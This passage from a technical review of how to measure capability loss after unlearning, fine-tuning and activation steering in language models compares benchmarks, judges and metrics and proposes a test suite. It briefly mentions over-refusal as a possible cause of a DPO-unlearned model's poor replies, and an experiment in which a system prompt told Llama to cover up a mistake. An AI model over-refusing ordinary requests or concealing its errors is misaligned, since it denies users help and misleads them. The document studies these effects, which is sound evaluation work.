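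Two other studies of unlearning use similar comparisons. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) compared the probabilities of forget-set tokens in unrelated Wikipedia text and found that NPO had shifted them considerably there too. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) tracked KL divergence through 20 training runs, one for each unlearning target. It stayed low in most runs and rose sharply in a handful, which were also the runs with the worst results. Like perplexity, KL divergence can therefore be used to detect problems during training with little compute.

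### Steered models

Averaging KL divergence over the whole reply is a particular problem for steering. *Steering Externalities* (2026) steered two models towards compliance or a fixed output format, and the KL divergence from the unsteered model was largest in the first few tokens of the reply. If the first three tokens of a 200-token reply each have a KL of 2 nats and the rest have 0.01, the average is 0.04. Those three tokens may determine whether the model answers or refuses, so it makes sense to report KL for the start of the reply separately.

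*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) uses a related measure, the average surprisal of the steered model's replies under the unsteered model, and compares it with the surprisal of the unsteered model's own replies. This average is the logarithm of output perplexity, so repetitive text can score well. The measure covers only the first 50 tokens, to keep replies of different lengths comparable. At high strengths, one steering method lengthened replies from about 360 tokens to about 1,000, and damage in the last 95% of a 1,000-token reply would not affect the score.

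### Fine-tuned models

The broadest evidence on fine-tuning comes from ordinary training to follow instructions and reason, not from safety training alone. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted answer flips across 12 benchmarks for almost 30 pairs of models. Between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, losses came to 10.8% of answers and gains to 11.4%. The balance differed widely by subject. In mathematics the model lost 7.3% and gained 19.3%, while in culture, a category of questions on sports and film recommendations, it lost 25.3% and gained 3.9%.

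Some of these flips may reflect the prompts, since the base models saw worked examples before each question and the instruction-tuned models did not. Harmon and colleagues also found that models trained on code sometimes put their answers inside a program, where the scoring software could miss them. They caution that an apparent loss may be a failure to elicit knowledge the model still has.

Their figures include a correction for lucky guesses. If a model's accuracy is a before training and b after it, on questions with k options, they subtract

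$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a}{k-1}\,(1-b)$$

from the share of answers lost, and the same amount from the share gained. The formula assumes that the two models guess independently. This may be reasonable for models that differ a lot and sample their answers, but it is a poor fit for a light intervention, after which the model will usually repeat its old guesses. For Llama 2 70B after 8-bit GPTQ compression, the formula predicts that 4.5% of answers would go from right to wrong by chance alone, and the true figure was about 0.1%. In the example with 60 losses and 60 gains in 1,000 questions, the correction would remove 5.3 of the 6 percentage points lost. Someone checking a safety intervention would do better to run the original model twice and count the flips.

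Counts of losses over many checkpoints can grow without any real forgetting. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) trained a model by reinforcement learning and found that accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps, while the number of problems it had once solved but now got wrong kept rising. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that up to 25% of a benchmark's questions had a correct answer at some checkpoint and a wrong one at the end. Even if its ability never changes, a model with a 50% chance of solving a problem at each checkpoint will almost certainly solve it at least once in eight, and will get it wrong at the final one half the time. Comparing only the original and final models, with several sampled answers per question, avoids this inflation.

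## Testing a model after unlearning

Counting flips reveals little if the benchmark doesn't test the ability the model lost. The usual benchmark after unlearning is MMLU, which never requires the model to write anything and has very few questions on subjects close to the ones developers want to remove.

### Why MMLU is a poor check here

An MMLU score usually depends only on which of the four answer letters the model gives the highest probability. Suppose the original model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.05, 0.80, 0.10 and 0.05, and B is right. After unlearning, a meaningless token has a probability of 0.999, and the letters share the remaining 0.001 in the same proportions. B now has a probability of 0.0008, which is still the highest of the four, so the answer counts as correct. If the model had to write its answer, it would almost certainly produce the meaningless token.

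For this reason Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, advise against using MMLU to judge how useful an unlearned model still is. They report it only so that readers can compare their results with older work. Their preferred measure is a win rate, for which a model judge compares the two models' replies to ordinary instructions:

$$\text{WR} = \frac{\text{wins} + 0.5 \times \text{ties}}{\text{wins} + \text{losses} + \text{ties}}$$

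In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model had to forget 100 facts about five historical events. The experimenters' own method, JensUn, trains the model to reply "No idea" to questions about the facts it must forget. An unlearned model that writes as well as the original scores about 0.5. The last column measures how varied the word sequences in the replies are, and low values mean repetitive text.

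| Model | MMLU | Win rate | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.6% | 0.50 | 637 |
| JensUn | 57.7% | 0.48 | 625 |
| SimNPO | 57.7% | 0.10 | 101 |
| NPO | 57.6% | 0.27 | 447 |
| RMU | 49.6% | 0.37 | 618 |
| Gradient ascent | 23.4% | 0.00 | 0 |

JensUn and SimNPO have the same MMLU score, but the judge rated JensUn's replies about as good as the original model's and SimNPO's far worse. RMU scored eight points lower than SimNPO on MMLU, but the judge rated its replies much better, so a developer who relied on MMLU would have wrongly ranked SimNPO above RMU.

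MMLU can detect total collapse, but not reliably. Gradient ascent reduced the score to chance in one experiment. In another, a small Phi-3 model had to forget ten famous people. Gradient ascent lowered its MMLU score only from 63.4% to 57.2%, but its win rate fell to 0.01, meaning it lost almost every comparison. After subtracting the 25% that guessing would earn from both scores, 84% of the original MMLU score remained.

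The variety score takes little compute and catches repetition, but it misses other faults. In the Phi-3 experiment, the model trained to decline through direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training, scored 722 for variety against the original model's 708, yet its win rate was 0.20. Over-refusal could explain this, since refusals can be varied but useless.

The other problem is that only 2.9% of MMLU's 14,042 questions are on virology (166), college biology (144) or computer security (100). If unlearning lowers accuracy on these 410 questions by 20 points and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall score falls by 0.6 points. That is slightly less than the smallest loss that a paired test on all of MMLU would usually detect if 10% of answers flip. Reporting accuracy on the three subjects separately requires no extra testing.

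### Choosing a letter and writing an answer

Fan and colleagues compared multiple-choice and written answers after removing knowledge of biological hazards from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They tested twelve methods. Five, including NPO and SimNPO, push the model's output probabilities away from the original's. Four, including RMU, disrupt its activations, and three, including DPO, train it to refuse. The multiple-choice tests of retained ability were MMLU, MathQA and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The written tests were GSM8K and IFEval, which checks whether a reply follows explicit instructions.

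One example is a question about the risks of synthesising virus genomes. The original model chose the right answer, B, and the models unlearned with NPO and RMU both chose D. When they had to write an answer instead, the NPO model repeated "@nate" five times, and the RMU model wrote "it is not the way it is added by someone". A benchmark that records only the letter would score both models as equally good at forgetting and would not show that either had trouble writing. But this is a single question about the forgotten subject, so it is not evidence that either model had trouble writing about anything else.

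Fan and colleagues then looked at the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. NPO had pushed the logits of all four letters down to similarly low values, well below those of the tokens in its gibberish. RMU's logits stayed closer to the original model's, but the letters ranked in a different order. RMU's wrong letter therefore came from a changed ranking of plausible answers rather than the general breakdown behind NPO's.

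Fan and colleagues conclude from their full set of tests that methods like NPO keep about as much multiple-choice ability as methods like RMU but lose much more in written answers. Their MMLU scores for Llama don't really support the claim about multiple choice. Llama scored 46% after NPO and 60% after RMU, a gap almost nine times the smallest difference that an unpaired test on all of MMLU would usually detect. MMLU alone would therefore have shown that NPO did more damage.

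A smaller experiment with Qwen2.5-14B is better evidence that multiple choice can hide a loss:

| Test | Format | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (hazardous knowledge) | Multiple choice | 36% | 32% |
| MMLU | Multiple choice | 72% | 76% |
| MathQA | Multiple choice | 51% | 53% |
| GSM8K | Written | 0% | 90% |
| IFEval | Written | 14% | 45% |

MathQA and GSM8K both test mathematics, MathQA with multiple-choice questions and GSM8K with problems that require a written solution. The RMU and NPO models score nearly the same on MathQA, but on GSM8K the RMU model solves 90% of the problems and the NPO model solves none. The zero may be a scoring error, because scoring software sometimes fails to find an answer in an unexpected format. The NPO model's low IFEval score suggests that the damage is real, and reading twenty of its GSM8K solutions would show whether it is. The table also lacks the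 original model's scores, so it shows that NPO did more damage than RMU but not how much either of them did.

A method can also look better on tests that require written answers. DPO's MMLU score was not clearly higher than those of the NPO group, and earlier work had concluded that DPO had no advantage in preserving ability. But its GSM8K and IFEval scores stayed close to the original model's.

To grade written answers to the hazardous questions, Fan and colleagues used an entailment model and counted the share of answers from which the correct answer followed. They repeated the grading with a larger entailment model and with GPT-4o mini as a model judge:

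| Model | Entailment model | Larger entailment model | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| ELM | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| DPO | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| RMU | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| NPO | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

All three graders ranked the models the same way, so the ranking does not depend on which one is used. But these scores measure forgetting, not retained ability, and gibberish also scores near zero. NPO's score of 0.02 could mean that the model lost the knowledge or that it could no longer write about the subject at all.

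The choice of unlearning benchmark also affects the baseline. TOFU and MUSE (a benchmark based on news articles and books) both require developers to fine-tune a model on the material before removing it. Fan and colleagues found that this fine-tuning alone lowered IFEval scores substantially. The fine-tuned model is the right baseline for measuring the effect of unlearning, but it has already lost some of the ability being tested.

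### Knowledge holes

GSM8K and IFEval contain little virology or chemistry, so they can miss damage close to the forgotten subject. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for this damage by writing new prompts for each unlearning target. They define a knowledge hole as a valid question, with an answer outside the forget set, that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly.

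They wrote the prompts on adjacent knowledge in three steps:

1. A language model picked keywords from the forget set. One forget set had 50 harmful exchanges on subjects such as drugs and weapons, with four keywords from each, and the other had 200 biology texts, with five from each.
2. It wrote a harmless open-ended question about each keyword. A text on mixing explosives, for example, might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking.
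3. GPT-4o mini removed invalid questions and any that the forget set could help answer. This left 161 of the 200 questions from the harmful exchanges, but only 105 of the 1,000 from the biology texts, probably because those texts contain so much harmless biology.

A model judge then graded the answers from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant gibberish or an incomplete answer. In the table, GAKL is gradient ascent with a penalty for changing predictions on the retain set, and LLMU is the variant from Yao and colleagues that also trains on unrelated answers. The searched prompts come from a second procedure, described below.

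| Method | Adjacent prompts scoring 1 | Searched prompts scoring 1 | MMLU, before and after | MT-Bench, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAKL | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5%, 51.6% | 6.70, 5.49 |
| LLMU | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5%, 51.2% | 6.70, 5.08 |
| NPO | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5%, 53.6% | 6.70, 6.04 |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5%, 57.4% | 7.26, 6.96 |

None of the original models' answers to adjacent prompts scored 1. After NPO, almost a third did, while MMLU rose by a tenth of a point. Ko and colleagues describe the changes on standard benchmarks as modest. That is fair for MMLU but not for MT-Bench, which scores written answers and picked up much of this damage. Its drops for GAKL, LLMU and NPO are all larger than the worst drop that Dutta and colleagues saw when they compressed Llama 2 70B.

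The 75.2% figure is for the worst of the four methods. It represents 121 of 161 prompts, so the margin of error is about seven points, and probably more because several prompts can come from the same exchange. The figure applies only to questions built from keywords in the forget set, which most users would rarely ask.

To find holes further away, Ko and colleagues trained another language model with reinforcement learning to write questions that the unlearned model answers badly. The reward was the full 10 for a valid question that produced gibberish and zero for an invalid question, with a bonus for variety. They collected the questions that scored 10, filtered them as before and removed near-duplicates, which left 75 for RMU and 300 or 350 for each of the other methods.

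Every prompt in this set had therefore already produced a failure before the final test. The 98.7% for RMU is 74 of 75 prompts, and we would expect a rate that high from the selection. It shows that holes exist and that a search can find them, but not how common they are. Estimating that would require prompts chosen without looking at the unlearned model's answers. The original model averaged 7.7 on the same 75 prompts and never scored 1. Selection doesn't explain that result, so the questions were reasonable and unlearning caused the failures.

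These prompts stayed close to viruses and vaccines for RMU, but covered cooking, folklore and everyday life for the three methods based on output probabilities. One prompt that failed for RMU asked only how virology relates to other sciences. The GAKL model repeated the word "here" when asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible. The difference in subjects suggests that RMU's damage stays closer to its target, but the search for RMU also started from different prompts and a different forget set, which could explain part of the difference.

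LLMU often gave fluent but irrelevant answers. Asked about the best way to lose weight, it wrote "Ah, the smell of freedom is so sweet, like sugarcane in Cuba". On the searched prompts, its answers averaged 2.7 out of 5 for fluency and 1.1 for relevance, whereas GAKL's were close to 1 for both. Output perplexity would probably detect GAKL's repetition but could easily miss LLMU's irrelevant answers.

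The most useful result for developers may be about when to stop training. After 600 updates with LLMU, 4% of answers to the harmful prompts were still harmful, and only 0.6% of adjacent prompts scored 1. After 740 updates, none of the answers were harmful, but 38.5% of adjacent prompts scored 1. Nearly all of the measured damage to adjacent knowledge occurred while training removed the last few harmful answers.

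Ko and colleagues also repeated LLMU with full fine-tuning (the main runs had trained only small added matrices), using three random seeds and three model judges. Depending on the judge, 21% to 24% of the adjacent answers scored 1, so the choice of judge made little difference. The average score fell from 7.3 to 5.2, but the standard deviation across runs was about 2, compared with 0.1 for the original model. Most of that variation probably comes from the training seed, so a result from one unlearned model may not hold for another trained the same way.

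Adding the discovered holes to the retain set over three rounds improved the model on the prompts it had trained on, but each new search found more holes. Developers who try this need fresh prompts for the final test, because scores on the training prompts will overstate the improvement.

### Forgotten, adjacent and generic material

*PreUnlearn* found that perplexity rises most on text closest to the forgotten material. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, turn this idea into a test set with three parts. The forgotten part covers what the model should lose, the adjacent part covers knowledge from the same field that it should keep, and the generic part is unrelated text such as Wikipedia articles. A test with only forgotten and generic material cannot distinguish an intervention that removes one hazardous subject from one that also damages the model's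 knowledge of the whole field around it.

They set three criteria for the adjacent part:

- No item may require the information that developers want to remove, because losing it would then be an intended loss.
- The original model must score well above chance, or there is little ability to lose. On the adjacent biology questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 77.5% and Zephyr-7B only 52.5%, with chance at 25%.
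- The material should really be close to the forgotten subject. Embedding similarity is a reasonable check here. For WMDP, the average similarity was 0.10 between forgotten and adjacent texts and 0.008 between adjacent and generic ones.

They also check whether the same weights matter for both the forgotten and the adjacent text, because texts on the same subject don't always depend on the same weights. Of the benchmarks they tried, the books part of MUSE had the adjacent text most similar to the forgotten text. Yet in Zephyr-7B, the forgotten text shared fewer important weights with this adjacent text than with Wikipedia. Leaving adjacent knowledge intact may be easier in such a case, so a good result is weaker evidence that a method is precise.

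The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B after unlearning hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. Large perplexity ratios are rounded to powers of ten. The biology column combines MMLU's questions on virology and college biology. The ATU method left the model almost unchanged, so its row can stand in for the original model.

| Method | Perplexity ratio, adjacent text | Perplexity ratio, generic text | Biology (310 questions) | Computer security (100 questions) | Rest of MMLU |
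|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATU | 1.0 | 1.0 | 64.2% | 82% | 65.7% |
| RMU | 10² | 1.0 | 60.6% | 58% | 64.7% |
| Adaptive RMU | 10⁵ | 1.0 | 49.7% | 32% | 61.4% |
| NPO | 10³⁰ | 1.1 | 64.2% | 58% | 62.9% |
| SimNPO | 10²⁹ | 1.1 | 62.6% | 48% | 60.8% |
| DPO | 10²⁸ | 1.0 | 63.2% | 70% | 64.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 10⁷⁰ | 10³ | 28.1% | 28% | 26.8% |

RMU left perplexity on generic text unchanged but raised it about a hundredfold on adjacent text. A developer who measured perplexity only on Wikipedia would have found no damage from RMU and hardly any from the next four methods. RMU also lowered accuracy on MMLU's computer security questions by 24 points, and on the rest of MMLU by one point.

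As in *PreUnlearn*, the size of a rise in perplexity poorly predicts how many answers the model gets wrong. NPO multiplied perplexity on adjacent text by about 10³⁰, which is a rise of 69 nats in the average loss per token. Yet the NPO model answered 199 of the 310 biology questions correctly, as many as the ATU model. The correct letters may have stayed the most probable, or the damage may appear mainly in long passages that resemble the research papers in the forget set, rather than in short exam questions. Testing the model on written answers to biology questions would help distinguish these explanations.

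The number of questions matters here too. In the main comparison by Ataee and Triantafillou, RMU's adjacent biology score falls from 77.5% to 60.0%. The biology scores are all multiples of 1/40 and the security scores are multiples of 1/20, which suggests that the comparison used only 40 biology questions and 20 security questions. On the full 310 biology questions, RMU scores 3.6 points below ATU, which is less than one standard error of an unpaired comparison. The loss in computer security is much clearer.

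Results for one model may not carry over to another. The same RMU settings barely affected Qwen3-32B, but on Zephyr-7B they lowered accuracy on the rest of MMLU from 60.4% to 51.9%.

### When internal measures and behaviour disagree

Ataee and Triantafillou also measure what happened inside the model. For each weight θᵢ, they compute how strongly the loss L on a set of texts C depends on it:

$$F_i(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\left(\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

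This is an estimate of the Fisher information. The internal shift is the size of the change in F between the original and the modified model, as a percentage of its original size. A precise method should cause a much larger shift on forgotten text than on adjacent text, and likewise a much larger drop in accuracy. In the table, the drops in accuracy are percentages of the original score:

| Method | Internal shift, forgotten | Internal shift, adjacent | Accuracy drop, forgotten | Accuracy drop, adjacent |
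|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.1% | 6.0% | 48.4% | 27.9% |
| Adaptive RMU | 6.4% | 6.6% | 53.9% | 49.2% |
| NPO | 6.1% | 12.2% | 29.4% | 16.4% |
| SimNPO | 6.6% | 11.6% | 32.0% | 22.9% |
| DPO | 7.6% | 17.8% | 9.3% | 6.6% |

Only RMU looks selective on both measures. The other four methods lowered accuracy more on the forgotten subject, but changed the model's internals more on adjacent text. Across all twelve methods in the study, the difference between the internal shifts on forgotten and adjacent text had almost no correlation (−0.13) with the difference between the accuracy drops.

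Ataee and Triantafillou leave open whether the internal changes have no immediate effect on behaviour or the questions fail to detect real damage. The enormous perplexity on adjacent text and the small number of multiple-choice questions behind the adjacent accuracy figures favour the second explanation. For DPO, even perplexity does not fully match the internal measure, because it rose more on forgotten text (by about 10³¹) than on adjacent text.

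The internal shift also appears to be an unreliable measure of damage. Gradient ascent, which wrecked the model, caused a shift of only 4.2% on forgotten text, less than RMU's 7.1%. In Qwen3-32B, NPO caused shifts of roughly 7% to 14% on the forgotten and adjacent texts, but the model still answered 83.0% of the hazardous biology questions correctly, compared with 81.5% for the original. The exam questions may not have triggered the change, or the test may have been faulty, for example because it ran the wrong version of the model. Reading a few of the model's written answers would probably show which explanation is right.

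Ataee and Triantafillou recommend using the internal measure to decide which models need further testing, which seems about right. It takes two to three hours per model on their hardware, whereas asking a few hundred open questions about adjacent subjects would often be quicker and would test behaviour directly.

### A recommended set of tests

A developer can run these tests roughly in order of cost, always on both the original and the modified model:

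1. Measure perplexity separately on adjacent and generic text at each checkpoint. It takes little compute and detects collapse near the target, which generic text alone can miss.
2. Read about twenty written answers from each of the forgotten, adjacent and generic parts. This exposes gibberish, fluent but irrelevant replies and faults in the scoring software. It also shows whether a low score on the forgotten subject reflects missing knowledge or an inability to write.
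3. Score multiple-choice questions on adjacent subjects separately from the rest of MMLU. The 410 questions in MMLU's virology, college biology and computer security sections can usually reveal a loss of about 4.4 points in a paired test if 10% of answers flip, so detecting smaller losses needs extra questions.
4. Ask at least 300 open questions about adjacent subjects, written before unlearning and without looking at the modified model's answers. These test knowledge and writing together, and the failure rate is a fair estimate for questions of that kind. If none of 300 independent questions fails, the true rate is probably below 1%.
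5. Run GSM8K and IFEval, or harder equivalents for a stronger model. They require long written answers on unrelated subjects, where NPO's damage to Qwen2.5-14B was obvious and MMLU barely showed it.
6. Repeat the open questions on a slightly earlier checkpoint and on a model trained with another seed. The LLMU results suggest that a few more updates can cause most of the damage, and that the amount varies a lot between runs.
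7. If the model is going to many users, search for knowledge holes as well. A search can find failures that nobody thought to test for, but developers should report them as examples and not as a failure rate.

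## Testing a model under steering

Unlearning produces one modified model, or at most a few checkpoints, while steering produces a different modified model at every strength. The damage generally grows with the strength, so a test at a single strength can make a method look better or worse than it is.

### Plotting effect against loss

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* steers Llama-3.3-70B away from toxic replies and measures the damage with AlpacaEval, in which a model judge compares the steered and unsteered models' replies to ordinary instructions. An undamaged model would win about half of these comparisons. With basic steering, the win rate was 37% at a strength of 1, 6% at 3 and 1% at 4. Someone who tested only one of these strengths could therefore report anything from moderate damage to a ruined model.

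The number itself means little outside one method. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes earlier work in which strengths below 50 changed a model's behaviour and preserved its capabilities. Yang and colleagues, in their comparison of 23 methods, ran one at strengths from 0.04 to 1 and another at strengths from 10 to 1,100. A plot that compares methods therefore needs the intended effect on its horizontal axis, not the strength:

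1. Run the original model, then the steered model at five or more strengths, starting low enough that almost nothing changes.
2. At each strength, measure the intended effect and the loss on every capability test, both relative to the original model.
3. Plot the loss against the effect and join the points for each method. End the curve where the effect peaks, because at higher strengths the text falls apart and the effect shrinks too.
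4. Compare methods at the same effect. The one with the lower curve does less damage there.

Suppose method A lowers a benchmark score by 2 points when it raises an honesty score by 20, and by 12 points when it raises honesty by 40. Method B, tested once, raises honesty by 32 and lowers the benchmark score by 5 points. A straight line between A's two results gives an estimated loss of 8 points at B's honesty gain, so the fair difference is about 3 points. Comparing B with A's stronger setting would put the difference at 7. If damage grows faster as the effect increases, the straight line overstates A's loss, and it would be better to run A at a strength between the two settings.

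### SteerScope and the AxBench score

SteerScope, which Yang and colleagues released in October 2026, is the broadest set of such plots so far. One of its 15 metrics measures the intended effect, eleven measure side effects, one measures how well the effect carries over to other languages, and two measure how much a method depends on its training examples. It covers 23 methods, of which 19 steer activations, two are kinds of prompting, and two are kinds of fine-tuning. The task is to make Gemma 2 2B and 9B bring one of 500 concepts into their replies, whether or not the concept fits the question.

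Earlier comparisons often used AxBench, a benchmark with a three-part score. A model judge rates each reply 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept (C), how relevant it is to the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The score is their harmonic mean:

$$O = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

It is zero if any part is zero. A reply with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5.

None of the three parts of the judge's score measures whether the answer is correct. The judge's instructions define relevance as a match in topic, regardless of how informative the reply is, and exclude completeness from the fluency rating. A fluent reply that names the right medicine but gives the wrong dose could get full marks. In SteerScope, the judged replies also stop at 128 tokens, so the score misses any damage that appears later.

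SteerScope keeps relevance and fluency as two of its eleven side effects. It adds MMLU, easy competition mathematics, IFEval, the language-understanding tests in SuperGLUE, TruthfulQA, two measures of social bias, refusals of harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones. Yang and colleagues express each loss as a fraction of the metric's range and average them:

$$D(\alpha) = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11} \frac{s_j(0) - s_j(\alpha)}{r_j}$$

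Here s_j(α) is the score on metric j at strength α, reversed where necessary so that higher is better, and r_j is its range.

The table gives results for the 9B model on 50 of the concepts, with each method at the strength that maximised its AxBench score. The written prompt is an instruction that another language model wrote for each concept, and the fixed prompt is one blunt template. A-PSR learns vectors for every layer and varies their strength from token to token. HyperSteer uses a second network to generate the vector. DiffMean, the basic method, subtracts one average from another, and the random control is DiffMean with the example labels shuffled.

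| Method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss | AxBench gain | Relevance loss, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| Fixed prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 | 0.27 |
| HyperSteer | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| DiffMean | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Random control | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

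A-PSR had a higher AxBench score than the written prompt, 1.18 to 1.03. But when Yang and colleagues counted all eleven side effects, no activation steering method on either model had both a stronger effect and a smaller average loss than the written prompt. A-PSR's average loss on the 9B model was 0.12, or 12% of each metric's range.

A developer who needs a strong effect might still reasonably choose A-PSR. It has a stronger effect than the written prompt but loses more relevance. The written prompt has only one strength, so the plots can't show how much relevance a more forceful version would lose. That loss might exceed A-PSR's, since the fixed prompt expressed the concept about as strongly as A-PSR did and lost two and a half times as much relevance.

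Weighting the eleven metrics equally is also a choice. Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings, and the written prompt stayed unbeaten in over 99.8% of them on both models. When they put most of the weight on a few metrics, the figure fell to 89% for the 2B model and 92% for the 9B model. An average loss of 0.12 could mean that all eleven metrics fell by 12 points out of 100, or that two fell by 66 and the other nine didn't move. For readers who care mainly about one or two abilities, it helps to look at the separate curves for those abilities.

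The models are small by current standards, and GPT-4o mini was the only judge of concept, relevance and fluency. The mathematics problems come only from the test's easiest level, so they could easily miss damage to longer reasoning. Most of the 500 concepts are topics for the model to mention, so a vector for honesty or refusal may have quite different side effects.

### Prompts in other languages

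SteerScope's vectors come from English examples. To test them on unfamiliar prompts, Yang and colleagues translated the test into Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, using an existing set of parallel instructions. They compared each steered model with the unsteered model in the same language, so the model's weaker Korean, for example, doesn't count as damage from steering.

On the 2B model, 13 methods, including both kinds of prompting and both kinds of fine-tuning, had a large enough effect in English to compare with other languages. Relevance loss was greater in the other languages for 11 of them, and fluency loss for 9. Some of the increases were tiny (0.001 in one case), but others were large. HyperSteer's relevance loss grew from 0.34 in English to 0.72 in the other languages, while its effect on the concept barely changed (0.79 in English and 0.80 elsewhere). On the 9B model, relevance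 loss grew for 14 of 15 methods and fluency loss for 10.

A developer who checked only that the steering still worked in Korean would have found nothing wrong with HyperSteer. Capability tests need to cover the kinds of prompts users will send.

### When weak steering raises a score

Yang and colleagues found several vectors that raised the 2B model's MMLU accuracy at low strengths, although the vectors were not meant to affect it. When they reversed these vectors, the gains disappeared or turned into losses. It seems more likely that some concepts push the model towards better exam answers, and their opposites push it away, than that any slight disturbance helps.

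A net change in score can therefore combine a loss from disturbing the activations with a gain or loss that depends on the vector's direction. Running the vector both ways gives a rough separation. If Δ(α) is the change in score at strength α,

$$\text{general} = \frac{\Delta(\alpha) + \Delta(-\alpha)}{2} \qquad \text{directional} = \frac{\Delta(\alpha) - \Delta(-\alpha)}{2}$$

If accuracy rises by 1 point at α and falls by 5 at −α, the general part is −2 and the directional part is +3. The steered model scores better than the original here, but it may score two points worse on tasks where the concept doesn't help. The calculation assumes that the disturbance does equal harm in both directions, which is unlikely to be exactly true, so it is more useful as a warning than as a measurement.

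Chance also produces small gains. Yang and colleagues tested many of their methods at 14 strengths, and luck usually inflates the best of 14 scores. As in Raj's tests, the chosen strength needs a second run on new questions. Even an improvement that holds up in that run can hide losses on individual questions, which answer flips would reveal.

### Coherence, MMLU and open-ended replies

The honesty experiments in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* show how much the choice of test can matter. A system prompt told Llama-3.3-70B to cover up a mistake it had made, and steering pushed the model back towards telling the truth. The researchers compared three methods:

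- **Uniform steering** adds the same vector to every token's activations.
- **The target method** changes only tokens whose activations lie on the dishonest side of a boundary, and moves them all to one fixed level of honesty.
- **The mirror method** changes the same tokens but moves each in proportion to its distance from the boundary, so tokens close to it barely move.

A model judge scored honesty and coherence from 0 to 100. The first row gives the unsteered model's scores under the dishonest prompt.

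| Method | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 94 | 82.2% |
| Uniform | 75 | 89 | about 69% |
| Target | 77 | 87 | 65.8% |
| Mirror | 62 | 89 | 78.9% |

The researchers chose each setting to maximise honesty while keeping coherence above 90% of its level under an honest prompt. All three methods passed that check. The target method lost 16 points on MMLU and the mirror method lost about 3, although their coherence scores differed by only two points. A developer who relied on judged coherence would have accepted a seriously damaged model.

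Uniform steering and the target method both did worse than the unsteered model on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, the two benchmarks of written answers, while the mirror method stayed close to it on both. The mirror method therefore did best on all three benchmarks, but the target method's loss was largest on MMLU. This is the reverse of what often happens after unlearning, where MMLU can stay almost level while the model's writing collapses. Neither kind of test is always more sensitive, so it makes sense to run at least one of each.

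The tests probably disagreed because they used different prompts. The judge rated coherence on conversations in which the model was about to lie, so the steering had something to correct. MMLU questions don't invite lying, but in Llama the activations for such neutral text fell near the boundary or on its dishonest side, and the target method still moved them the full distance. The same method lowered the MMLU score of a second model, Qwen3.6-27B, by only about 0.6 points. Capability tests should therefore use ordinary prompts that need no correction, and a good result on one model is weak evidence about another.

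The mirror method's advantage is probably smaller than the table suggests, because it raised honesty only to 62, while the target method raised it to 77. The researchers didn't try the mirror method at a higher strength, so nobody knows how much it would damage capability if it reached 77.

Tests on single replies can also miss damage that builds up over a conversation. In ten-turn conversations with a vector for compassion, uniform steering raised the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn, while the share stayed stable with the mirror method. A few long conversations are therefore worth adding to the tests of any model that will be used for them.

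Coherence sometimes falls along with ability. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested feature steering, which turns individual features of a model's activations up or down. Accuracy fell from 66% to 46% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama and from 87% to 73% on a 70-billion-parameter one. Coherence scores fell from 4.62 to 2.24 on the smaller model and from 4.94 to 3.89 on the larger one. Simple prompting changed the behaviour modestly and kept accuracy and coherence at the level of the untouched model. The researchers caution that they used one steering method, one benchmark and one model family.

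*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar loss of capability from strengthening a feature for refusal. The model resisted attempts to trick it into harmful answers, but its scores fell on several benchmarks, even for safe inputs apparently unrelated to refusal. Steady coherence is therefore weak evidence that a model has kept its abilities, although a drop in coherence is a clear warning of damage.

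### Side effects on 67 behaviours

Even SteerScope's eleven side effects cover only a small part of what a vector might change. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) lists 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, empathy and detecting harmful intent, and measures how steering one affects the others in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5-7B. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of the behaviours responded reliably to their own vectors.

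The experiment tested each vector at five strengths, sampling four replies per strength to each of 96 prompts. A model judge scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. The size of a side effect is the slope of a line fitted to the scores against strength, multiplied by the width of the range of strengths. This method needs about 128,000 replies per model.

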